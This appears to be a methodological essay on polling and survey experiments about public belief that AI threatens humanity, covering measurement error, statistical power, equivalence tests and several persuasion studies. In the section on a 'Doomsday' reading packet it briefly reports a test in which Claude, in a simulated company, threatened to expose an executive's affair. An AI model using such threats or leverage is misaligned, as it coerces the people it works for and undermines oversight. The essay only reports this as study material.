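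When polls ask different questions, changes over time are easier to compare than levels. In 2026, 39% of Gallup's respondents and 55% of Quinnipiac's chose "more harm than good". These figures don't necessarily conflict, because 52% of Gallup's respondents chose "equal amounts of harm and good", an answer that doesn't appear in Quinnipiac's results. Both polls found that opinion had soured since 2025, by 8 points in one and 11 in the other, which is better evidence of a real change than either number alone.

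### The events of 2026 as a test

Between the break-ins disclosed in July 2026 and the laboratories' calls for slower progress in September, the public received more warnings about AI than any experimenter could deliver. By September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. If strong evidence and prominent messengers can change people's belief that AI threatens humanity, that belief should have changed during these months.

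On the Reuters/Ipsos question, the share of voters who see AI as a threat to humanity was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025. The later poll had 3,526 registered voters, so a large hidden shift is unlikely. In the same two polls, opposition to the government using AI to pick targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57%. The stable share of concerned voters is some of the best evidence that the national level of concern is hard to shift, but the polls were 14 months apart. Concern could have fallen during the winter and recovered after July, just as YouGov's figure fell and recovered between 2023 and 2025.

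YouGov's results suggest the opposite. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and moderates' views didn't change, the rise among liberals would have lifted the national figure by almost 5 points. That rise could have happened at any time in those three years, so the summer's events may not have caused it. Democrats and Republicans had also come to see AI differently by then. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious.

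The two results may be compatible. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI *could* put humankind's future at risk, so someone who agreed in 2025 could not report in 2026 that she had become more frightened. On YouGov's scale, she could move from "not very concerned" to "somewhat concerned" and be counted in the headline figure. A run of alarming news might deepen the worry of people who already accepted the possibility without persuading many who didn't.

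Opinions about AI's harms in general moved little over the summer. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*), and in late September 53% did. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That increase is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the August poll came after the July disclosures, so it can't serve as a baseline for them. Pew's June poll is a good baseline, but it will be useful only when Pew repeats the question.

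Polls from different pollsters are a poor way to fill the gaps, because their questions differ. In early June, Jain found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and in October ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% of adults saw a high risk of it. The 6-point difference isn't good evidence that opinion changed over the summer. Most people would call a 20% chance of extinction a high risk, even though it isn't likely, so the October question should have produced a higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the Fox News result from March with Quinnipiac's from September would be even less reliable, because both the subject and the answer scale differ.

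Even a perfect pair of polls would leave the cause of any change uncertain. Almost everyone was exposed to the news, so there was no control group, and a midterm campaign, layoffs and disputes over data centers happened at the same time. Researchers could compare people who followed the news with people who didn't, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

### Going back to the same people

None of these polls can show whether individuals give consistent answers or switch back and forth like the residents of the invented town of Ashby. Only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can show that, and it isn't always obvious which surveys are panels. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that Americans expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021, based on the institute's survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). Anthis, Pauketat,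 Ladak and colleagues (2024) call AIMS "longitudinal", which can suggest that the same people answered each time, but the Sentience Institute questioned 1,232 adults in late 2021 and an independent sample of 1,169 in 2023. AIMS can therefore show that public opinion changed, but not which people changed their minds or how many moved in the opposite direction.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) runs a true panel. Between June 16 and July 19, 2026, it interviewed 1,320 American adults in a survey that covered AI. Of these, 1,241 had also answered the previous wave in February and March. They made up 93% of the earlier sample, a very good retention rate. Panels usually lose people who care less about the subject, and those people's answers may well be the least consistent, so a panel with heavy losses tends to make opinion look steadier than it is.

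Published panels that ask the same people about AI and human extinction more than once are very hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, which asked for the probability twice within one survey. But people can remember what they answered ten minutes earlier, so the survey understates how much their answers would vary over a month. How stable individuals' answers are is mostly unknown, and claims that the belief is "stable" usually rely on national percentages.

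### Converse and the people with no opinion

Researchers suspected that many survey answers were close to random long before there were polls about AI. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, but the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes should have added up, and the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well.

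Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on the question and that the rest had none and answered as if at random. He called their answers *non-attitudes*. People give them because an interviewer has asked and it feels awkward to have nothing to say. Answers about whether AI threatens humanity may well be non-attitudes, because they concern an event that has never happened, caused by systems that few people understand, and pollsters typically want an answer within seconds.

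In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen argued from the same kind of evidence that most people do have stable views, but that vague questions record them badly, a problem called *measurement error*. Because "concerned" is ambiguous, a woman might on Monday answer about how likely extinction is and on Thursday about how bad it would be, giving different answers without having changed her view. If Converse were right, educated people and those interested in politics should have answered far more consistently than others, but Achen found little sign of that.

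The two explanations can produce identical poll results. Imagine that 1,000 people, evenly split between yes and no, answer a question several times, and that 200 of them switch between any two interviews. There might be 600 people with fixed views and 400 who answer at random, so that about half of the 400 switch each time. Or all 1,000 might have fixed views but each give an answer that doesn't match their view about one time in nine. Two or three interviews aren't enough to distinguish these cases. After ten, about 600 people would never have switched in the first case, compared with about 300 in the second. Ten interviews are probably too expensive, so researchers more often offer a "don't know" answer or ask people how sure they are.

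People who answer survey questions at random may be easy to influence, since a short article could give them their first opinion on the subject, though they may forget it by the following week. But if nearly everyone has a settled view that pollsters measure badly, and an article barely moves the average, then people are resisting its argument.

### Separating noise from change

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to use three interviews with the same people to estimate measurement error separately from real change. His method uses the correlations between the interviews. A correlation of 1 means that people's answers in one interview perfectly predict their answers in another, and a correlation of 0 means that they don't predict them at all.

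Heise distinguishes error from real change by their effects over time. Error lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same amount, whether they are a month or a year apart. Real change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation between the first and last waves more than between neighboring ones. Each observed correlation is then reliability multiplied by stability. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, and *stability* is how closely people's true views in one wave match their true views in another.

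Write r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second waves, r₂₃ for the second and third, and r₁₃ for the first and third. Then:

- r₁₂ = reliability × stability from wave 1 to wave 2
- r₂₃ = reliability × stability from wave 2 to wave 3
- r₁₃ = reliability × stability from wave 1 to wave 2 × stability from wave 2 to wave 3

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities and leaves the reliability. Suppose a panel survey on the belief that AI threatens humanity gave r₁₂ = 0.60, r₂₃ = 0.60 and r₁₃ = 0.55 (invented figures). The reliability is (0.60 × 0.60) / 0.55, or about 0.65. Dividing r₁₃ by the reliability gives the stability from the first wave to the last, 0.55 / 0.6545, or about 0.84.

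After the correction, people's true views on AI at the end match those at the beginning quite closely. About a third of the variation in any single wave is noise, so the raw correlation of 0.55 makes their views look less stable than they are. If that correlation had been 0.60, like the other two, the stability would have been 1, and all the inconsistency would have been error. If it had been 0.36, the reliability would have been 1, and every changed answer would have been a real change of mind.

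The formula depends on strong assumptions. The question must be equally reliable in every wave, which is doubtful if a year of headlines has taught people what the question means. Errors in one wave must be unrelated to errors in the next, which won't hold if people remember and repeat their earlier answers. Views in the last wave must depend on views in the first only through views in the middle one. Three correlations are just enough to solve for the unknowns, with none left to check the assumptions, so a fourth wave is worth the money. The results are also sensitive to small errors in the correlations. If the correlation between the first and last waves were 0.50 instead of 0.55, the reliability would rise to 0.72 and the stability would drop to about 0.69.

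Heise's method can't settle the argument between Converse and Achen. For the 600 people with fixed views and 400 coin-tossers, all three correlations are 0.60, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.60 and a stability of 1. It gives the same result for the 1,000 people who each answer wrongly one time in nine. Correlations also don't change when everyone's answer shifts by the same amount. If each person's estimate of the chance of extinction had gone up by 10 points after the summer of 2026, the national average would have risen by 10 points, but Heise's stability would still be 1.

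## Designing a test of brief persuasion

An experiment can detect a shift that moves everyone's answer the same way, which Heise's method misses, because it includes people who never received the message. But almost any choice researchers make in designing the experiment can make the threat belief look more or less resistant to persuasion than it is.

### Random assignment and the control text

If people could choose whether to read the article about AI catastrophe, those who were already worried would probably choose it more often, and the groups would differ from the start. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

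The comparison only works if people stay in the study. Suppose the treatment and control groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 600 already believe AI threatens humanity. The article annoys 40 of the unworried readers so much that they close the survey. Now 600 of the remaining 960 readers hold the belief, or 62.5%, compared with 60% in the control group. The article seems to have raised belief by 2.5 points, although it changed nobody's mind.

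The control text should take about as long to read as the persuasive one and cover a topic unrelated to AI, such as gardening. An article about AI in hospitals might also change people's answers, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Comparing two persuasive texts is worse, because the difference between the groups doesn't show which text changed people's answers. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated an experiment in which some participants read that genetically modified crops prevent blindness and others read that their health effects are uncertain. In one national sample, support differed by 16 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large difference, but the favorable text could have raised support, the unfavorable text could have lowered it, or both. A study that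 compares a warning about AI with a reassurance has the same problem unless a third group reads an unrelated text.

### Asking before as well as after

In most survey experiments, researchers ask the question once, after the message. They avoided asking beforehand because they feared that people would stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real effect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking once with asking repeatedly in six studies. The two approaches tended to give the same results, but asking repeatedly gave much more precise estimates of the effects. They encouraged researchers to ask repeatedly, and many have.

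Jordan and colleagues checked this on a larger scale, running six experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 people in all. Asking twice shrank the effects by about 20% on average. It also reduced the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, by about half across all the experiments. The reduction was only 31% to 48% in those where some people got one message and others got another or none, which is how researchers would normally test an article about AI. The gain in precision is still usually worth the shrinkage, and they recommend asking twice for most research.

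It isn't clear why the effects shrink. About 30% of people gave a different answer the second time, and half of those said their view had stayed about the same, which suggests they had forgotten their first answer and so could hardly have been sticking to it. The shrinkage was much stronger among people who judged correctly whether their answer had changed, which fits the idea that some people remember their first answer and try to be consistent. But the message affects who judges correctly, so Jordan and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive. Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't reduce the shrinkage.

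A study can create resistance to persuasion by asking about a belief before trying to change it. If researchers ask about the threat belief before and after participants read an article, but ask about hiring software only after, the article's effect on the threat belief may shrink by a fifth while its effect on views of hiring software doesn't.

Some researchers give every participant both texts in random order and ask the question after each one. This is risky in a persuasion study because the first text can still affect answers given after the second. Suppose the warning raises belief in the threat by 3 points and the effect lasts for the rest of the survey. The groups differ by 3 points after the first text, but they don't differ after the second, because by then everyone has read the warning. Averaging the two comparisons gives 1.5 points, half the true effect.

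Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that, in general, the average is wrong by half the difference between the two orders in how much the first text carries over into the second answer. Researchers often test for such a difference and proceed if the result isn't significant. But when Liu and Zhang added such a difference to real data, the test did not detect it. They like the design but want researchers to explain why carryover should be equal in both orders, which would be hard to argue for a warning and an article on gardening.

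### What to measure and what to say

To compare the belief that AI threatens humanity with attitudes toward specific uses of AI, researchers should ask the same people about both, in random order, because someone who has just estimated the chance of human extinction may judge hiring software more harshly.

A one-sided message shows how far an argument can push people when nobody answers it. A balanced message is closer to what people meet in ordinary life, but an average effect of zero is then hard to interpret, because the two sides may have canceled out or pushed different people in opposite directions. In another experiment that Jordan and colleagues repeated, some participants learned that Democrats tended to favor importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tended to oppose it. The parties moved apart, which an average across everyone could have hidden. Liberals and conservatives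 already differ in how much they worry about AI ending humanity, so a text that quotes politicians might also move them apart.

A follow-up some weeks later shows whether an effect lasts. But people who answered the question in the first survey may feel that their opinions ought to be stable, and so give the same answer again. In a study of framing, the political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper avoided this problem by asking their key question only in the final survey. The drawback is a less precise estimate of the effect, because researchers can't adjust for each person's earlier answer.

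### How many people it takes

Researchers call a difference *statistically significant* if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when the message has no effect. *Power* is the probability of getting a significant result when the message has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

Suppose 60% of the control group hold the threat belief and the article raises this to 63%. The number of people needed in each group is

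n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 0.03² ≈ 4,100

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much yes/no answers vary from person to person, and the last part is the effect squared. Because of the square, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

If researchers know how people answered before the message, they can subtract much of that variation. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, researchers need only 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many people, or about 1,500 per group. A correlation of 0.8 is a reasonable guess because it cuts the standard error by 40%, which is in the middle of the range that Jordan and colleagues found for experiments of this kind. But those experiments were about familiar subjects such as foreign aid, and answers about extinction may be less consistent.

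| Effect to detect, starting from 60% | Correlation with the earlier answer | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | no earlier answer | 4,100 |
| 3 points | 0.8 | 1,500 |
| 3 points | 0.6 | 2,600 |
| 2.4 points (3 points, shrunk by a fifth because researchers asked twice) | 0.8 | 2,300 |
| 1.5 points (half of the effect has faded after a month) | 0.6 | 10,600 |

The last row shows that a study just large enough to detect the effect on the same day will usually miss what remains of it a month later, even if no one drops out. When researchers report that such an effect "disappeared", their sample may have been too small to detect it.

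With 100 people per group, a study has 80% power only for effects of about 0.39 standard deviations or more (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). On a question that 60% of people answer with yes, that is about 19 percentage points. If the article really adds 3 points, a study of this size that doesn't also ask the question before people read the article has about a 7% chance of a significant result. A difference would have to be at least 13 points to be significant, so if the study did detect the effect, it would overstate it more than fourfold. Small studies can therefore lead researchers to conclude either that nothing changes people's belief that AI threatens humanity or that a single article changes it enormously.

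Testing whether an article changes one opinion more than another takes even more people. Suppose an article raises opposition to hiring software by 3 points, which is statistically significant, and belief that AI threatens humanity by 2 points, which isn't. The effects differ by only 1 point, so these results don't show that the threat belief is harder to change. To detect a 3-point difference between the effects, researchers would need more than 8,000 people per group if answers to the two questions are unrelated, and fewer if they are correlated.

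### When there is little room to rise

A *ceiling effect* occurs when most people already give the top answer. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the 2023 statement, so the talk could raise that figure by at most 7 points.

Even a mild ceiling effect can distort comparisons between topics. Suppose a message convinces one in ten of the people who don't already hold the view it argues for. If 80% already believe AI threatens humanity, that share rises to 82%. If 40% oppose AI in hiring, opposition rises to 46%. The second rise is three times as large, although the message was equally persuasive among the people it could still persuade. Dividing each rise by the share of people who were initially unconvinced gives 10% in both cases.

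Dividing by the number of people who don't yet hold the threat belief isn't a perfect correction either. The 20% who still don't hold it after a year of alarming news are probably harder to convince than the average person, so the corrected result may still show resistance, and that resistance may be real. Asking for a probability instead of a yes helps, because someone who already thinks extinction is possible can still move from 5% to 15%. Testing a reassuring message as well is inexpensive and useful, since a belief that has no room to rise can still fall.

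### Pleasing the researcher, or not paying attention

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*, and it would make a belief look easier to change than it is.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by repeating five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling some of them the hypothesis in advance. Knowing the hypothesis did not change the effects. The researchers then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for confirming it. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased one effect by 14 points and another by 5, but it made no difference in the samples from a commercial survey company.

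This is reassuring for large effects but less so for small ones. Mummolo and Peterson calculated that, on the most pessimistic reading of their data, people who guess the hypothesis unaided could inflate an effect by 2 to 3 points, from about 18 to 21. Such guessing could therefore account for all of a 3-point change in the threat belief. de Quidt (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, encouraged participants to please the experimenter in 11 standard tasks and estimated limits on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 6 points on a question that 60% answer with yes. Ordinary studies don't push participants like this, so the typical distortion should be smaller. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to handle the problem. But according to *The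 Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, demand can produce false positives in large online samples when the true effect is zero, and a test of brief persuasion needs such samples.

Demand effects may be weak because participants aren't paying attention, an explanation that the statistics blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) attributes to a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson also found that many participants couldn't identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it. If a third of participants skip the article and the other two thirds change by 4.5 points, the overall effect is 3 points. That is the right figure for a campaigner who wants to know the effect of delivering a leaflet, but it understates how much the argument persuades people who read it. Researchers can check attention before assigning the texts and drop people who fail.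 Dropping people based on a later check can bias the results, because the article may affect who fails.

### Random switching and too many questions

Inconsistent answers occur in both groups, so comparing the groups keeps researchers from mistaking inconsistency for persuasion. A report that an article "converted 20% of skeptics" means little without the same figure for skeptics in the control group. But even with a control group, inconsistent answers make a real effect look smaller, because some newly convinced people still say no and some unconvinced people say yes. If one answer in nine doesn't match the person's view, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people with fixed views, a real 3-point change appears as about 2.3 points. Detecting it then takes nearly 7,000 people per group instead of 4,100. If people answer questions about extinction less reliably than questions about hiring software,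 their belief that AI threatens humanity will look harder to change, even if the message changes both views equally.

Asking about many uses of AI raises the chance of a false positive. If an article has no effect on attitudes toward ten specific uses, and the results are independent, there is still a 40% chance that at least one attitude will show a significant change at the 5% level. A researcher might then report that the article changed opinion about, say, self-driving cars but not the belief that AI threatens humanity. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With eleven questions, that lowers the power to detect a 3-point change in the threat belief from 80% to just under half. It is better to choose one main question before collecting data and label the rest exploratory.

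### "Not significant" is not "no effect"

A non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the message had no effect. They may also be unsurprising if the message had a large effect. Lakens searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles containing the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a non-significant result. Economists do this too. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* examined 81 recent articles from top journals and reports that, for the average claim of no effect, between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind it failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was negligible.

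Two studies of the same article could both find that 60% of the control group and 61% of the readers see AI as a threat to humanity. If one study has 100 people per group and the other has 5,000, neither difference is statistically significant, but only the larger study can rule out a large effect.

A *confidence interval* is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. In the small study, the 95% interval runs from −13 to +15 points, so the article might have had a large effect in either direction. In the large study, it runs from −0.9 to +2.9 points.

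Researchers use an *equivalence test* to check whether they can rule out any effect big enough to matter. They should choose the smallest effect they would care about before seeing the data. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, use the example of back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better after a change of roughly 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale. No such convention exists for the threat belief, so this section uses 3 points. The researchers then run two tests, one of whether the effect is below +3 and one of whether it is above −3. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between those limits. In the large study, that interval runs from −0.6 to +2.6, so the effect is too small to matter by this standard. In the small study, it runs from −10 to +12, so the result is inconclusive. Even if the true effect is exactly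 zero, a study needs about 4,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In the large study, a 1-point difference is about five times as likely if the article does nothing as if it adds exactly 3 points. In the small study the ratio is 1.03, so the data hardly favor either hypothesis. The ratio also depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative is an effect of exactly 1 point, the large study slightly favors that effect over none. Researchers usually spread the alternative over a range of possible effects, and including implausibly large ones shifts the Bayes factor toward "no effect".

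### A checklist for a reported null result

1. Did chance decide who got the message? How many people dropped out of each group?
2. What did the control group read? If it was another text about AI, the comparison may understate the effect.
3. Where did the belief start, and how far could it have moved on the scale?
4. What is the smallest effect that the study had an 80% chance of detecting? If the authors don't give it, the sample size and the formula above will provide a rough answer.
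5. Does the confidence interval include effects that you would care about? If it does, the study hasn't ruled them out.
6. Did the researchers choose a smallest effect of interest in advance and test against it? If they report a Bayes factor, what was the alternative?
7. Is there any sign that people actually read the message?
8. How many outcomes did the researchers test, and which one did they name as the main one beforehand?
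9. If they say that the threat belief resists persuasion more than some other opinion, did they test the difference between the two effects? Did they measure both opinions in the same way?
10. If the effect "faded", how many people came back, and could the follow-up have detected half of the original effect?

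## Trials of short texts about AI catastrophe

The largest trials of a short text about AI catastrophe took place in 2024, two years before the break-ins and the laboratories' warnings of 2026. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, five about its current harms, five about its benefits, or nothing. Each headline came with the first few lines of its story. To keep the style the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

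The study surveyed 3,000 Americans on February 1, another 3,000 people on May 21 (half of them British) and 4,800 Americans on June 13. In February and June, it asked participants how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each of several problems, and it calls their answers ratings of AI's *capability*. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in February and 0.25 points higher in June. The February difference is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point and the other 72 not moving.

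In June the researchers also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the difference was 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the length of the scale, compared with about 6% for the 0.25-point difference on the five-point scale. Chance alone would produce a difference of 0.31 or more about 4% of the time, and the result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered across the three experiments. The two June figures don't necessarily conflict. The 95% interval for the ten-point estimate runs from almost nothing to about 0.6 points, or 7% of the scale, so the same true effect could have produced both.

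### What a quarter of a point amounts to

The main text of the article gives no standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. But a reader can recover an effect in standard deviations from a P-value and the size of the groups:

effect in standard deviations ≈ t × √(2 / n)

Here n is the number of people per group, and t is the difference divided by its standard error. A P-value of 0.04 corresponds to a t of about 2.05. With 1,200 people in each of the four June groups, the effect on the ten-point scale is 2.05 × √(2/1200), or about 0.08 standard deviations. If only half of each group answered on that scale, n is 600 and the effect is about 0.12.

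This method can't give a standard deviation for the five-point results, because the article rounds their P-values to 0.00. For the June rating of AI's capability to cause *immediate* harm, however, it reports a difference of 0.12 and a P-value of 0.02, which imply a standard deviation between 0.9 and 1.3. If answers about catastrophe spread about as widely, the headlines raised the five-point rating by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the average reader of the headlines gave a higher rating than about 60% of the control group. On the ten-point scale, the figure is about 54%.

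An effect of 0.2 to 0.3 is respectable for five headlines. It is also larger than 0.13, the average limit de Quidt found for the effect of participants trying to please the experimenter. The ten-point result is not larger than that limit, so such participants could in principle account for all of it.

Part of the effect has little to do with catastrophe. People who read the catastrophe headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms such as bias and job losses, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June (the June difference was not statistically significant after the correction). These increases were between half and two thirds as large as the rise in the catastrophe rating, although the headlines were not about immediate harms. Reading five alarming stories may make AI seem more powerful in general, and the effect on the threat belief in particular may be closer to 0.1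 points than to 0.3.

### "Will cause or be capable of causing"

The capability question combines two judgments, so someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no obvious answer to it. After the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi suspected a similar problem, that the question mixed how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. In May they replaced it with two questions, one about how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and one about how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

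This makes the June experiment the best chance to see whether headlines change how *likely* people think a catastrophe is, which is closer to the threat belief than capability is. But the main text reports the effect of the catastrophe headlines for the capability rating and not for the likelihood rating. The abstract refers to increased "concerns for catastrophic risks", but the reported regressions support a narrower claim, that people became somewhat readier to say that AI will or could cause a catastrophe. That evidence also comes entirely from Americans, because the May experiment left out the capability question.

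Participants in June rated the impact of a catastrophe, should one happen, about as high as the impact of immediate harms and of AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi take this as a sign of balance. More likely, people use the upper part of a ten-point scale for anything serious, which leaves no room to rate extinction higher, or participants were picturing something much milder than extinction. Otherwise, the ratings would mean that participants thought the end of humanity would matter about as much as misinformation. The scale is therefore a poor measure of beliefs about the worst possible outcome.

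### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The experiments were meant to settle a different dispute, over whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI demonstrably does today. Critics argue that it does, that the future systems it concerns are speculative, and that the distraction suits the technology companies. If they are right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias, deepfakes and lost jobs.

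The catastrophe headlines mostly did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. If anything, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms. They also raised the rated likelihood of immediate harm by 0.36 points on the ten-point scale in May, but by only 0.07 in June, and neither result was significant after correction. The rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points in May, the largest change in any rating that the main text reports, with a corrected P-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. That drop looks like distraction, but in June, with more people, the same rating rose by 0.11 points. The average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that there was no consistent evidence of distraction seems right.

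*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, rightly notes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulation. People who worry about extinction welcomed the result, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants can rate both kinds of risk as high as they like, but attention, newspaper space, research money and regulators' time are limited. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, a claim that no survey of individual readers could refute. Hoes made a more limited claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term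 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Asking people to choose between outcomes would be a fairer test of displacement. Participants in the February and May experiments also ranked outcomes, and a ranking can show displacement because one outcome must move down when another moves up. The main text doesn't include these results. They would be useful, although one reader's five-minute ranking is very different from how a parliament allocates its time.

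### Eight pages of warnings

A longer text might have more effect than five headlines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether it matters if a text describes an AI system as thinking and deciding, and found no detectable effect. Between January and May 2026, the researchers paid Americans without a computing background $16.50 each to answer questions before and after reading seven to eight pages about AI. The task took 38 minutes on average. Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations. Two covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two covered the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each topic had one version with humanlike language and one without it.

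The fifth packet, called "Doomsday", was included to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind at all. It contained excerpts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report in which its model Claude, in a simulated company, threatened to expose an executive's affair. Participants were randomly assigned to packets, and 97 read this one.

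On five-point scales, participants' view of AI's overall effect on society worsened by 0.40 points, and their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell by 0.32. The Bayes factors, above 147,000 for the first result and about 37 for the second, strongly favor a change over no change. The last excerpt, in which models from several companies misbehaved in tests, may have contributed to the second result. Views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed, and a combined measure of those views gave moderate support for no change.

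The questions closest to the threat belief asked about loss of human control. The score fell by 0.14 points after people read eight pages on catastrophe, but the Bayes factor of 0.68 was inconclusive. Someone who read only these results would conclude that even extensive warnings do little to change the threat belief.

The scores before and after reading can't be compared directly, because the questions were different. Before reading, participants said whether they agreed that AI can influence people's opinions, that humans may come to rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override. Afterward they said whether AI may act in ways nobody understands, whether humans may be unable to control the harm it does, and whether humans may no longer be able to turn it off. The later statements are much stronger, so people agreed with them less. Even in the four neutral groups, which read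 nothing about catastrophe, the score fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points. It fell least among readers of the Doomsday packet.

Hou and colleagues report these averages in an appendix but test the Doomsday group only against its own earlier answers. Comparing it with the other groups cancels out the effect of the change in questions and gives a very different result. The table combines each pair of neutral packets.

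| Question (five-point scale) | Change, Doomsday readers | Change, chatbot-technology readers | Change, recommendation-system readers | Doomsday effect against chatbot readers | Doomsday effect against recommendation readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 | +0.21 | +0.58 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.53 | −0.48 |

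Measured this way, the packet raised belief in loss of control by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and views of society and of testing moved by about half a point. The threat belief seems to have responded much like the other views. If the other groups' scores varied as much as the Doomsday readers' scores, chance would produce a gap of 0.21 points about one time in forty and a gap of 0.58 almost never.

The estimated effect depends on which neutral group is used as the control, and it is debatable which is better. The packets on chatbot technology included an article about how nobody fully understands these models, and a later question was about AI acting in ways that nobody understands. Reading that article probably raised agreement, so the chatbot readers were not really a neutral control and 0.21 is probably too low. Readers who had just spent half an hour on recommendation systems, which Netflix uses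 to suggest films, may have found it silly to worry about switching AI off, so 0.58 may be too high.

Another reason for caution is that a reading test excluded 3 of the 100 Doomsday readers but 63 of the 400 people who read about chatbot technology, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable. Before reading, the groups' scores on loss of control were almost identical, but one of the two chatbot groups had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society than the Doomsday readers (1.84 against 2.25). The 97 remaining Doomsday readers are also a small group. Still, the Doomsday text is the longest of those discussed here and, on the available numbers, had the largest effect.

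### One argument at a time

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published polls in September 2024 in which people gave their probability of disaster before and after reading a single argument of a few lines. In the largest poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

Much of that movement can be explained without persuasion. If the arguments had no effect and people just didn't give the same number twice, the 35% who moved, about 175 people, should have split roughly evenly between up and down. They split about 100 to 75. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 75 who moved down offset 75 of those who moved up, which leaves 25 people, or one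 respondent in twenty, whose movement needs another explanation. The arguments may have persuaded more people than that while putting others off, but the poll can't show it.

Participants' written comments suggest the same. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate of the probability of disaster from 26% to 0%.

One of the eleven texts was a decoy. It had the same introduction as the others, "Here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It prompted less upward movement than most of the real arguments but more than two of them, and people rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise.

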